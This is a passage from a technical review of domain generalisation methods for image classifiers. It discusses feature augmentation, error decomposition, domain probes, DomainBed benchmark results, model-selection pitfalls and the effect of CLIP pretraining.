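where the whole training set counts as the first augmentation set. The first term makes the new head w_k do well on the hardest augmentation set. The second makes the encoder φ preserve the features that earlier heads wᵢ need.

In Colored MNIST, the first round learns mostly colour, so the augmentation set contains the digits whose colour disagrees with their label. A head that follows colour fails on this set, and one that reverses colour fails on the full training set. Shape is right 75% of the time on both. The results by round fit this account:

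| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 85.1% | 71.9% | 84.9% |
| Accuracy on the retention set | – | 88.1% | 43.8% |
| Test accuracy | 11.1% | 70.6% | 10.1% |

The third round undoes the improvement, probably because the digits still misclassified after round two are mostly those with flipped labels, which colour predicts well. To save memory, the experiments also use a lighter version of FeAT that keeps only the latest sets and head, so the digits on which colour fails are no longer kept separate. Choosing a round by training accuracy alone would favour the first or third. The fall in retention accuracy is a better warning and can be measured without test labels.

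FeAT adds features but does not determine which ones the final classifier should use. Chen and colleagues therefore froze the encoders and trained new heads with several objectives, including V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between domains. The last column gives results for the usual practice of continuing to train the encoder after ERM. All figures are test accuracy on Colored MNIST.

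| Objective | Frozen ERM features | Frozen FeAT features | ERM features, not frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 12.4% | 17.3% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 70.6% | 67.3% |
| V-REx | 66.0% | 70.8% | 68.6% |

Richer features hardly improve an ERM head, which still relies on colour. They improve IRM by 10.8 points when the encoder stays frozen, but by only 3.3 points compared with the usual practice.

The features matter less on real data. Chen and colleagues refitted heads on five datasets from WILDS, a collection of tasks with natural differences between domains. They used extra data in which the spurious correlation does not hold, except for Camelyon17, where they used a random split of the training and test data. Performance is measured differently for each dataset, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

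| Dataset | Ordinary ERM | Refitted head, ERM features | Refitted head, FeAT features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 74.3 | 95.1 | 95.3 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 55.5 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| FMoW | 33.6 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| iWildCam | 28.2 | 23.2 | 23.5 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 51.1 | 48.0 | 49.3 |

On Camelyon17, the new head adds about 21 points and the richer features add 0.1. This agrees with Rosenfeld and colleagues. But on iWildCam and Amazon the refitted head does worse than the original one, so refitting does not always find the best head for the features. A refitted head can also do poorly because the extra data are too few or too different from the test data.

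### Dividing the error into four parts

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separate the possible faults with four error rates:

- E₀ is the model's error on the training domains.
- E₁ is the test-domain error of the best head fitted to the test domains alone.
- E₂ is the test-domain error of the best single head for the training and test domains together.
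- E₃ is the test-domain error of the model's own head.

The encoder stays fixed throughout. The differences between successive errors give the contribution of each failure mode, and they add up to E₃.

| Failure mode | Contribution | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training underfitting | E₀ | The model does not fit even the training domains |
| Test inseparability | E₁ − E₀ | No head can separate the classes in the test domains |
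| Training–test misalignment | E₂ − E₁ | The training and test domains need different heads |
| Classifier non-invariance | E₃ − E₂ | A shared head exists, but training chose another one |

The refitted head of Rosenfeld and colleagues estimates E₂, so its large advantage over ordinary training is a sign of classifier non-invariance.

Colored MNIST shows why the final error is not enough to tell whether the features or the classifier is at fault. The classifier head that does best on the training data follows colour whether the encoder keeps only colour or both colour and shape.

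| | Colour only | Colour and shape |
|---|---|---|
| Training underfitting | 15 | 15 |
| Test inseparability | −5 | −5 |
| Training–test misalignment | 80 | 15 |
| Classifier non-invariance | 0 | 65 |
| **Test error** | **90%** | **90%** |

Both models are wrong 90% of the time, but only the second would improve with a better shared head. (One contribution is negative because reversed colour is more reliable in the test domain than colour is in training. Galstyan and colleagues note that this is possible but saw no case of it in their experiments.)

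Their experiments used a harder version of Colored MNIST, in which each digit class has a colour that changes at random from domain to domain. For nearly all the methods, including ERM, CORAL and DANN, each domain's classes remained separable, but the error on unseen domains usually exceeded 80%. Most of this error came from misalignment, classifier non-invariance or both. The exception was a method that penalises statistical dependence between the representation and the domain. With the right penalty weight, its error on unseen domains was 9%, the same as in training. A larger weight made the representations collapse.

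On Camelyon17, test inseparability was the largest part of the error for models that performed well, so even a head fitted to the unseen hospital would have made many mistakes. This seems to contradict the 95.1% that Chen and colleagues reached by refitting. The two groups may have measured different hospitals, since Galstyan and colleagues did most of their analysis on the validation hospital and Chen and colleagues used data from the test hospital. Inseparability also varied greatly between random seeds and during training. At the test hospital, the head was the main fault in the first few epochs, and the features deteriorated later.

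Galstyan and colleagues therefore tried to prevent this deterioration by freezing the encoder from the start. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels and trained only a linear head on the tissue slides. With plain ERM and no weight decay, its error was 9.7% at the validation hospital and 7.0% at the test hospital, compared with 16.4% and 28.7% for a network trained from random weights. Freezing may not explain all of the improvement, because the frozen network also had a different architecture and was pretrained. IRM and GroupDRO heads on the same frozen features did slightly worse than the ERM head.

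### What a domain probe can detect

Galstyan and colleagues also train probes to identify the domain from the representation, and subtract chance accuracy from each probe's accuracy. A score of zero means that the probe does no better than chance. They use the same kind of classifier for the probe as for the head, usually a linear one, so that the score excludes domain information the head could not use.

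They run three versions of this test. The first compares only the training domains, the second adds the test domains, and the third compares training and test domains separately within each class. In the original Colored MNIST with equally common classes, colour has the same overall distribution in every domain, so a probe given only colour does no better than chance in the first two versions. In the third, it picks the correct domain out of three 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

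The third version needs labels from the test domain. With only the two training domains, a probe within each class reaches 55% accuracy, where chance is 50%. It would do no better than chance if colour predicted the label equally well in both domains. A probe on the training domains can also miss feature contamination, in which the harmful feature does not predict the label in training at all.

In the harder version of Colored MNIST, nearly every method made the training domains indistinguishable, but the unseen domains were still easy to recognise. So even when a probe identified the training domains no better than chance, the representation was not necessarily invariant on other domains. A representation that maps every picture to the same point also passes all three tests, and something similar happened in the PACS experiment with the strongest alignment penalty.

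Galstyan and colleagues prove that a model makes no errors at test if it makes no errors in training and its representations match within each class across all the training and test domains. But checking that the representations match requires test labels, and anyone who has those can measure test accuracy directly.

Probe accuracy well above chance does not prove failure either. A probe could clearly identify which hospital a slide came from using the frozen ImageNet encoder's features, yet a head on those features had an error of only 7.0% at the test hospital. On Camelyon17, the error at the unseen hospital did not correlate with how easily a probe could tell that hospital from the training hospitals.

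### Scoring features by necessity and sufficiency

A feature can be stable across domains and still be useless, such as the direction an animal faces. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, propose to score parts of the representation by their effect on predictions. They divide the representation into segments and make two changes to each one:

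- To test sufficiency, they keep the segment and replace all the others with values from random training pictures. SF is the resulting error rate.
- To test necessity, they replace only that segment. NC is the share of predictions that are still correct.

A useful segment has low values of both. Its score is

−max SF − max NC,

where each maximum is over the training domains, so the segment has to be useful in all of them. (An optional third term rewards segments whose replacement leaves the prediction unchanged, which works against the necessity test.)

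This test requires each segment to have the same meaning in every domain. If segment 3 represents stroke width in one domain and tilt in another, replacing it tests two different things. Cheng and Li therefore first train an encoder together with a generator that reconstructs the picture from the segments. They can also start from a pretrained encoder. They then train a classifier on all the segments, score each segment, keep the few that score highest and train a new classifier on those.

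Cheng and Li trained one model on clean, noisy, blurred and low-contrast digits and tested it on rotated, inverted, thick and thin ones. Keeping three segments gave an average accuracy of 87.9%, against 57.9% for ERM and 73.0% for the best competing method. On PACS, with two domains for training and two for testing, the method averaged 91.4%, against 83.5% for ERM and 85.7% for the best competitor, and had the highest accuracy on five of the six splits. They report no run with randomly chosen segments, so some of the gain may come from the encoder or from using a smaller representation.

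The theorem states that segments with causal features score higher than those with spurious ones. It assumes that the encoder has already separated the two kinds into different segments, and that the causal features determine the label exactly. Colored MNIST violates the second assumption because some labels are flipped, and the score selects the wrong feature on that dataset. Even if one segment holds colour and another holds shape, the classifier could still follow colour.

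| Segment | Largest SF | Largest NC | Score without the optional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 20% | 50% | −0.70 |
| Shape | 50% | 90% | −1.40 |

Colour scores higher because replacing it changes the predictions, while replacing shape does not. The method would keep colour and discard shape, and the new classifier would have 10% accuracy in the test domain.

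## Results on the standard image benchmarks

Probes and feature scores can help explain why a model fails on a new domain, but most papers compare methods by their accuracy on held-out domains. These comparisons mostly use five image datasets. Chen and Seghouane (2026), in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, counted the images in all of them except DomainNet because earlier papers give different numbers.

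| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 7 | 9,991 |
| VLCS | Four older collections of photographs | 5 | 10,729 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, everyday photographs | 65 | 15,588 |
| Terra Incognita | Four wildlife cameras | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from photographs to quick doodles | 345 | almost 600,000 |

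Terra Incognita is the benchmark closest to the wildlife example used so far. Its mixture of animals is very uneven. At one camera, 4,500 of the 9,767 pictures show opossums and three show birds. In PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, the domains differ mainly in style.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that, unlike in Colored MNIST, the domain in these datasets changes how the pictures look but probably not how they should be labelled. Backgrounds and textures can still mislead a model, but none of the five datasets contains a strong cue that someone has deliberately reversed. A method that removes such cues may therefore gain little on them, even if it works perfectly.

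### The DomainBed protocol

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed because papers used different networks, datasets and ways of tuning, which made their results hard to compare. On the five datasets above, every method starts from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trains with the same random alterations to the pictures, such as crops and changes of colour. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Hold out one domain for testing, and split the pictures of every domain into parts of 80% and 20%.
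2. Train 20 networks on the larger parts of the other domains. Each network has its own randomly drawn settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of any penalty.
3. Choose one of the 20 by a fixed rule and measure its accuracy on the held-out domain.
4. Do the same with every other domain held out, and average the accuracies.
5. Repeat the whole procedure three times with new settings, splits and starting weights.

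A method can look good because the random search happened to find good settings for it. The fifth step repeats the search so that the standard error includes this variation.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three rules for choosing a network. Training-domain validation picks the network with the highest accuracy on the smaller, held-out part of each training domain. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation holds out each training domain in turn, trains on the rest, picks the settings that work best on the held-out domains, and then retrains on all the training domains. Oracle selection uses labelled images from the test domain, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark a method.

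### What DomainBed showed in 2020

The first comparison covered nine methods and seven datasets (the five above, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST) and involved training 45,900 networks. Under training-domain validation, ERM averaged 67.0%. The best specialised method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%, while DANN, CDANN and IRM scored between 66.0% and 66.4%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. On DomainNet, the largest dataset, ERM scored 41.2%, CORAL 41.8%, DANN 38.4% and IRM 35.7%.

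ERM also beat the best previously published results, with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the improvement came from stronger data augmentation, careful tuning and a larger network than the ResNet-18 used in most earlier work on PACS and VLCS. They add that competing methods might improve with the same changes, so their result does not refute the earlier papers.

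This finding concerns the methods of 2020. Several later methods report gains of three or four points over ERM.

### Scores with a ResNet-50

The table below combines three kinds of result. Rows marked "DomainBed" give the published scores from the 2021 version of the benchmark, as Yeom and colleagues list them. Rows marked "self-reported" come from the people who proposed the method. Rows marked "re-run" come from Chen and Seghouane, who retrained many existing methods under one set of settings. All figures are accuracies in per cent. "Training" means training-domain validation. Chen and Seghouane say they follow DomainBed's protocol but do not specify which of the three rules they used.

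| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Average | Source | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 68.9 | DomainBed | Training |
| IRM | 83.5 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 68.5 | DomainBed | Training |
| DANN | 83.7 | 78.6 | 65.9 | 46.7 | 68.7 | DomainBed | Training |
| CDANN | 82.6 | 77.5 | 65.8 | 45.8 | 67.9 | DomainBed | Training |
| MMD | 84.6 | 77.5 | 66.3 | 42.2 | 67.7 | DomainBed | Training |
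| CORAL | 86.2 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 70.3 | DomainBed | Training |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 72.0 | Self-reported | Training |
| RC-Align | 87.5 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 52.6 | 73.0 | Self-reported | Training |
| CRO | 84.6 | – | 69.3 | – | – | Self-reported | Training |
| ERM | 84.1 | 74.5 | 67.1 | 49.0 | 68.7 | Re-run | DomainBed protocol |
| CDANN | 83.6 | 76.2 | 66.7 | 48.9 | 68.9 | Re-run | DomainBed protocol |
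| CORAL | 82.9 | 75.6 | 67.3 | 41.6 | 66.9 | Re-run | DomainBed protocol |
| ADRMX | 84.6 | 75.6 | 66.6 | 47.2 | 68.5 | Re-run | DomainBed protocol |
| CPCNet | 85.5 | 75.9 | 69.3 | 47.4 | 69.5 | Self-reported | DomainBed protocol |

Chen and Seghouane list the same published scores for ERM, CORAL and SWAD, and took the SWAD scores from its original paper.

In the DomainBed rows, CORAL is the only alignment method with a higher average than ERM, by 1.4 points. On PACS its advantage is 0.7 points, all of it from the test with paintings held out, where CORAL scores 88.3% and ERM 84.7%. CORAL does slightly worse than ERM on cartoons and sketches, and 0.3 points better on photographs.

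SWAD, which Cha and others proposed in 2021, gains 3.1 points without comparing the domains. It trains a network much as ERM does, then averages the weights over many training steps to reach a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights hardly change the loss. On PACS, SWAD beats ERM by 4.6 points on paintings, 2.6 on cartoons and 3.2 on sketches. Chen and Seghouane also list published scores for an ensemble of weight-averaged networks, and these average 73.1% over the four datasets. ERM with weight averaging and ensembling can therefore do at least as well as the best method in the table, which averages 73.0%.

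The 73.0% is the score of RC-Align, the method Yeom and colleagues propose based on their bound. It combines a class-conditional alignment loss with meta-learning. Each training step first makes a trial update to the network, using the classification and alignment losses on all but one of the training domains. It then changes the original weights so that the network does better on the remaining domain after such an update. Yeom and colleagues report ERM scores identical to the published ones, which suggests that they compared new runs of RC-Align with old runs of ERM. Some of the 4.1-point gain may therefore come from differences in the set-up.

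*Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) presents Causal Robust Optimization (CRO), which trains a network by ERM, then freezes the encoder and refits the head against artificial domains. An adversary creates these domains by shifting the representations in ways that remain consistent with the training data. CRO scores 0.9 points below ERM on PACS, but 2.8 points above ERM and 0.6 above CORAL on Office-Home. However, CRO starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each picture, while the ERM and CORAL scores come from the 2021 benchmark. Different pretraining could explain part of the gain.

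CPCNet, Chen and Seghouane's method, looks for a set of perpendicular directions along which the features are uncorrelated in every training domain. Unlike CORAL, it allows the variance along each direction to differ between domains. It trains with a joint loss rather than in stages.

### Staged methods without comparable scores

Most of the staged methods described earlier are missing from the table because their papers used other networks or other tests. IRSS and Feature Alignment and Restoration both used a ResNet-18, and both score lower on PACS than ERM does with a ResNet-50. Comparing results across network sizes would mix the effect of the method with that of the network.

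The experiments on Iterative Feature Matching, Invariant-feature Subspace Recovery, Compositional Feature Alignment and Feature Augmented Training do not measure average accuracy on the held-out domains of the five benchmarks.

Three methods have partial results with a ResNet-50. The MatchDG results cover only PACS, and the Domain-Adjusted Regression results leave out Terra Incognita. The ERM baselines for these two methods differ by 1.8 points on PACS.

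The third, Progressive Feature Alignment (PFA), would come first in the table on PACS and Office-Home, but the thesis that reports its scores contains the inconsistencies described earlier. The thesis also gives a low PACS score for the baseline, ADRMX. Chen and Seghouane give the published score as 85.9% and got 84.6% in their own run, both higher than the thesis's figure. Against the published score, PFA's gain on PACS falls from 5.6 to 2.7 points.

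### How much the baseline moves

The published ERM score on Terra Incognita is 46.1%, but Chen and Seghouane got 49.0% when they ran ERM themselves. This 2.9-point difference is about twice CORAL's published gain over ERM (1.5 points) and three quarters of SWAD's (3.9 points). RC-Align's gain is 6.5 points over the published baseline but 3.6 over the newer one. Comparing a method run under newer settings with the old baseline can therefore show a gain of almost three points on this dataset even if the method is no better than ERM.

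This difference could be due to chance, since the two scores have standard errors of 1.8 and 0.8 points. Chance is a less likely explanation for VLCS, where ERM fell from 77.5% to 74.5% and the standard errors are about half a point. The changes on different datasets nearly cancel, so they don't show up in the four-dataset averages, which are 68.9% and 68.7%.

The re-run also changed the ranking of the methods:

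| Method | Published average | Re-run average |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 70.3% | 66.9% |
| ADRMX | 70.0% | 68.5% |
| ERM | 68.9% | 68.7% |
| CDANN | 67.9% | 68.9% |

The order is exactly reversed. CORAL went from 1.4 points above ERM to 1.8 below, mostly because its accuracy on Terra Incognita dropped from 47.6% to 41.6%.

The re-run may not be the better guide. Chen and Seghouane used SWAD's training configuration, with the same batch size, dropout and label smoothing for every method. This keeps conditions equal but may suit some methods better than others. CORAL is sensitive to its penalty weight, so a poor choice of weight could reduce its accuracy more than ERM's. Chen and Seghouane were also comparing these baselines with a new method of their own.

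DomainBed's own scores have changed between versions. On Terra Incognita, under training-domain validation, MMD scored 49.3% in the first version of the paper, the best of all nine methods, but 42.2% in the later figures, the worst of the alignment methods. The cameras' unequal mixtures of animals do not by themselves explain the drop. Matching overall distributions is harmful when class proportions differ, but the mixtures were just as unequal when MMD came first. Over the four datasets in the table, CORAL's lead over ERM grew from 0.2 points in the first version to 1.4 in the later one.

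### Choosing a model without test data

Some of this instability comes from how the trained network is selected. In the 2020 tests, ERM scored 47.2% on Terra Incognita under training-domain validation and 52.7% under oracle selection, which uses labels from the test domain. This 5.5-point gain came without changing the training method and was larger than SWAD's published gain on that dataset. On Office-Home, ERM scored 0.4 points lower under oracle selection, partly because oracle selection could use only the final weights of each network.

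IRM depends on the selection rule even more. On Colored MNIST, averaged over the three choices of held-out domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5% with oracle selection. With training-domain validation, they scored 51.8% and 52.0%. IRM can learn to use shape on this dataset, but networks that use colour score better on validation data from the training domains, so training-domain validation selects one of those.

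Jalaldoust and Bareinboim show the same difficulty on PACS. They plotted the error of many CRO networks on the training domains against their error on the held-out domain. Nearly all the networks misclassified 2% to 5% of the validation pictures. Among networks with the same validation error and held-out domain, the error on that domain varied by about 20 percentage points. With sketches held out, for example, it ranged from roughly 15% to 30%. Training-domain validation gives little basis for choosing between such networks, yet the choice can matter far more than any of the gains in the table.

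Sampling noise also makes the choice harder. With sketches held out, the other three styles contain 6,062 pictures, so the 20% used for validation is about 1,200. A measured error of 3% then has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so many of the small differences between networks could be due to chance. The wide spread comes from CRO networks with different settings and at different stages of training, so it may be narrower for ERM.

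On Colored MNIST, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim compare CRO with fourteen methods from DomainBed, using training-domain validation. When the held-out domain is the one with reversed colours, all fourteen score about 10%, while CRO scores 76.0%. This is the clearest success of a staged method under a model-selection rule that uses no test data. On PACS, CRO does slightly worse than ERM, which fits the suggestion that the natural benchmarks contain few strong cues that reverse.

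However, the result does not show that CRO separated shape from colour. A classifier that uses only shape is wrong about 25% of the time in every domain. Many of the CRO networks were wrong on 35% to 42% of the training-domain pictures but 22% to 30% of the test pictures. To do better in the test domain than in training, a network has to use the opposite of the training colour rule. For example, a classifier that follows shape 80% of the time and this reversed rule 20% of the time would have an error of 37% in training and 22% at test. It would do worse than a shape classifier in a domain where colour agreed with the label again.

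Test accuracy can also influence a result through settings that the random search does not cover. Chen and Seghouane tried 24 combinations of two CPCNet settings, the number of directions and the number of steps used to find them. The averages over the four datasets ranged from 68.0% to 69.5%. Their main result is the best combination's 69.5%, which suggests that they chose the two settings by accuracy on the held-out domains. The mean over all the combinations is 68.8%, only 0.1 points above ERM's 68.7%, so most of the 0.8-point gain over ERM could come from picking the best of 24.

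### What a fair test of staging would hold constant

None of the scores above isolates the effect of separating features in successive steps. A fair test would compare a staged method, which introduces its losses in order, with a joint version that has the same modules and applies all the same losses from the start. A third version with the stages in a different order would show whether the proposed order matters or any division into stages would work as well.

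Both versions would need the same pretrained weights, image augmentations and weight averaging. Otherwise a gain from SWAD or better pretraining could look like a gain from staging. They would also need similar amounts of computation, because extra computation can raise accuracy by itself, as the ensemble of weight-averaged networks shows. RC-Align takes 1.45 times as long to train as ERM, and ADRMX needs about twice the memory.

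Tuning is harder to equalise because a staged method has additional settings, such as when each stage ends and how much weight each loss gets in it. If both versions get 20 random trials, the search covers the staged version's larger range of settings less thoroughly. If its designers fix the extra settings by looking at test accuracy, it has an unfair advantage. A reasonable comparison would include these settings in the search and use the same rule, without test data, to end each stage and to choose the final network.

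The guarantee for Iterative Feature Matching depends on using new domains in each round. A controlled test of this would compare new domains with reused ones while keeping the total number of domains and images the same. PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita each leave three domains for training, but two rounds with separate pairs would need four.

Two experiments come close to such a test. Yeom and colleagues added the parts of RC-Align one at a time on VLCS. Accuracy rose from 77.5% with ERM to 79.6% with the alignment loss, 80.2% with meta-learning's two-step update, and 81.0% with mixup, which trains on blends of different pictures' representations. The two-step update therefore added 0.6 points, compared with 2.1 for the alignment loss. They did not test ERM with only mixup added.

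Chen and Seghouane tested a second version of their method, PP-CPCNet, with one to six successive layers. Each layer projects the features onto half as many directions as the one before, down to a minimum of 16, much as each round of Iterative Feature Matching reduces the number of dimensions. Repeating the reduction did not help on these four datasets: a single layer gave the best average, 69.2%, and two to six layers gave between 68.3% and 68.8%. Because all the layers train together, the experiment tests repeated reduction within a network, not training in stages.

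Differences this small need many repetitions to confirm. In Chen and Seghouane's run, ERM's standard error over three repetitions was 0.3 points on PACS and 0.8 on Terra Incognita. If a staged and a joint version had similar errors, the difference between them would have to be about 0.8 points on PACS and 2.3 on Terra Incognita to reach twice its standard error. Using the same splits and random seeds for both versions could reduce these thresholds. The test should also include at least one dataset where a cue reverses, because average accuracy on the natural benchmarks may hardly change even when the separation succeeds.

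## What large pretrained models change

The ResNet-50 scores above come from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Newer papers usually start from CLIP, which was trained on at least 400 million captioned images from the web. Switching to CLIP raises accuracy more than most methods do. In *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) list ERM's average accuracy over the five standard datasets as 63.9% with a ResNet-50 and 72.2% with a CLIP ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer. The best ResNet-50 method in their table averages 68.3%.

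CLIP averages 70.2% on the benchmarks with zero-shot classification, meaning without any training on them. Its image and text encoders were trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's vector with the vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a horse" and chooses the phrase whose vector is most similar.

These scores complicate the comparison between methods because the pretraining data may include the held-out domain. A PACS experiment can hold out every sketch in the dataset, but captioned sketches are common on the web. A method may then score well by preserving features CLIP already had, without separating robust from non-robust features itself. Terra Incognita, which consists of wildlife camera images, is an exception. Zero-shot CLIP scores only 33.4% on it, below ERM with a ResNet-50.

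### Splitting the benchmark by what CLIP already recognises

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested two explanations for high accuracy after fine-tuning. The first is that the pretraining data contained images similar to the test images. For each test image, they found the most similar image in LAION-400M, the dataset used to pretrain their CLIP model, and measured the cosine similarity of the two. This similarity only weakly predicted whether a fine-tuned model would classify the test image correctly.

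The second explanation, which they call the Alignment Hypothesis, is that accuracy depends on how well CLIP learned to connect the picture with its class name. "Alignment" here means agreement between an image vector and a text vector, and has nothing to do with matching domains. The score is

cos( f_I(picture), f_T("a photo of a [class]") ),

where f_I and f_T are CLIP's image and text encoders before any fine-tuning and the class is the true one. This score predicted accuracy much better, even though the model had since trained on the other domains. Accuracy was almost zero for some low scores and close to perfect for high ones.

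Some of the failures at low scores are labelling errors. Teterwak and colleagues inspected samples by hand and found too many wrong labels below a score of 0.15, so they discarded those pictures. This removed 12.4% of VLCS and 7.6% of DomainNet. They also discarded the few pictures above 0.4, which often contain the class name as text. They split the rest at 0.21, where accuracy began to rise steeply, and called the upper part "in-pretraining" and the lower part "out-of-pretraining". These names are slightly misleading, because the score does not show whether a picture was in the pretraining data. CLIP may have seen a similar picture and learned little from it.

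Every method trained on the original datasets with a CLIP ViT-B/16. The table gives accuracy on held-out domains, averaged over the five datasets.

| Method | What it does | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | No fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | Fine-tunes on pooled data | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | Matches covariances across domains | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
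| LP-FT | Trains the head first, then the whole network | 72.0% | 47.7% | 66.3% |
| SAGM | Seeks flat regions of the loss | 73.2% | 46.9% | 67.3% |
| Attention tuning | Trains only the attention layers | 78.4% | 51.8% | 72.7% |
| SWAD | Averages weights during training | 78.6% | 51.1% | 72.2% |
| MPA | Averages weights after an initial period | 79.8% | 53.0% | 73.6% |
| VL2V-SD | Distils CLIP's image and text outputs | 81.6% | 53.7% | 74.9% |
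| MIRO | Keeps features close to CLIP's | 81.7% | 52.4% | 75.0% |
| MIRO + SWAD | Combination | 83.6% | 55.3% | 77.0% |
| MIRO + MPA | Combination | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| CLIPood | Keeps weights and outputs close to CLIP's | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Oracle | Fine-tunes on all domains, including the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

ERM does worse than zero-shot CLIP on both parts, so ordinary fine-tuning destroys useful features. The best methods limit how far the network moves from its pretrained state, average its weights, or do both. CORAL, the only method in the comparison that matches features across domains, scores below ERM on both parts.

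Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretrained features and fail to learn new ones that generalise. The first half has good support, because the best methods beat the oracle on the in-pretraining part of PACS and Office-Home.

The second half is less certain. CLIPood beats zero-shot CLIP by 5.7 points on the in-pretraining part and by 9.0 on the out-of-pretraining part, so fine-tuning on the training domains helps with pictures that CLIP had learned poorly. But the out-of-pretraining pictures are also inherently harder. For example, they include VLCS pictures in which a car is a small part of a street scene. The oracle scores 15.2 points lower on the out-of-pretraining part than on the in-pretraining part, compared with a drop of 27.6 for CLIPood. However, the oracle also starts from CLIP, so some of its drop may come from pretraining.

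Much of the remaining gap comes from Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife camera pictures. On its out-of-pretraining part, zero-shot CLIP scores 4.5%, the best method 24.9% and the oracle 83.2%. A network can recognise the animals after training on labelled pictures from the same camera, but training on the other three cameras is not enough. Without Terra Incognita, CLIPood averages 66.4% on the out-of-pretraining part and the oracle 74.0%. Wildlife cameras are the clearest case in which pretraining leaves the original problem unsolved.

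CLIP results vary between papers as much as ResNet-50 results do. ERM averages 65.5% in this comparison and 72.2% in the table by Cheng and colleagues. SWAD is 6.7 points better than ERM in the first and 3.3 points worse in the second. Both use a ViT-B/16, but the pretraining data and training settings can differ, so scores are safer to compare within a table than between tables.

### Telling the classifier which domain it is in

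Pretraining may also make information about the domain less useful. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary pooled ERM, which learns f(x), with domain-informed ERM, which learns f(x, m), where m describes the domain, for example "a pencil sketch". Domain-informed ERM also receives m at test time, an advantage that the usual rules of domain generalisation do not allow.

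Their theory explains when m can help. Under posterior drift, the best prediction for the same input changes with the domain. Let γ be the smallest possible margin between the most probable class and the second, once x and m are known. Let ε be the probability that two randomly drawn descriptions lead to different best predictions for the same input. The best domain-informed classifier then has an error at least

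γε/2

below that of the best pooled classifier. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, for instance, the gain is at least 10 percentage points.

Without posterior drift, one classifier is best in every domain, and m cannot improve on it. But m can still help a model that is too simple to represent that classifier. Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 2 in one domain, where the label changes at 1, and from 4 to 6 in another, where it changes at 5. A classifier with a single threshold must get half of one domain wrong. Given the domain, it can move the threshold and make no errors. A more flexible classifier could also make no errors using x alone, so m should help less as models grow.

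Zhu and colleagues tested this prediction on PACS, where a picture's class hardly depends on its style. They froze each image encoder and fitted a linear classifier, both with and without the embedding of a short description of the style. The DINO models in the table learned from images without captions.

| Backbone | Pooled ERM | Domain-informed ERM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 95.0% | 95.4% | 0.4 |
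| CLIP, large | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.0 |
| DINOv2, small | 87.6% | 89.0% | 1.4 |
| DINOv2, large | 96.1% | 96.3% | 0.2 |
| DINOv3, small | 91.7% | 93.3% | 1.6 |
| DINOv3, large | 95.4% | 96.2% | 0.8 |

The gain from describing the domain is smaller for the larger model in every family, but it disappears only for the large CLIP model. With that model, a linear classifier trained by plain ERM matches the published score of PromptStyler, a specialised method that uses the same backbone. Using a larger backbone helps far more than describing the domain. For DINOv2, it raises the score of pooled ERM by 8.5 points.

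The shrinking gains fit the theory, but they could also reflect less room for improvement. The description removes nearly the same share of errors from both DINOv3 models, 19% for the small one and 17% for the large one. The test also differs from the theory in keeping the classifier linear while the encoder grows. In a linear classifier, m can only raise or lower each class's score by a fixed amount for the whole domain, so it cannot change which image features the classifier relies on.

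On data with strong posterior drift, the gain was much larger. In one experiment, each domain was a person who rated the sentiment of sentences, and raters often disagreed about the same sentence. Adding each rater's demographic profile raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. The profile's twelve fields may come close to identifying a person, so this result may depend on how closely the test raters resemble those in training. For Amazon reviews, adding 20 other reviews by the same writer raised average accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

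### Separating features with prompts

CLIP's text encoder offers another way to separate features. A prompt is the text that accompanies a class name in CLIP's input, such as "a photo of a". Prompt tuning replaces these words with learned vectors while the encoders stay frozen. Image encoders can also take similar learned inputs.

The method of Cheng and colleagues, called PADG, uses separate prompts for domain-invariant and domain-specific content. Unlike most of the earlier "staged" methods for deep networks, it really does train in successive steps:

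1. GPT-3, a large language model, describes each class in each training domain. It then extracts what the descriptions of a class have in common. For a horse, the shared part covers body shape, while colour and background are specific to a domain. GPT-3 also describes each domain.
2. PADG learns one text prompt for each class and one for each domain. A classification loss trains them, and a squared-distance loss keeps their embeddings close to those of the descriptions.
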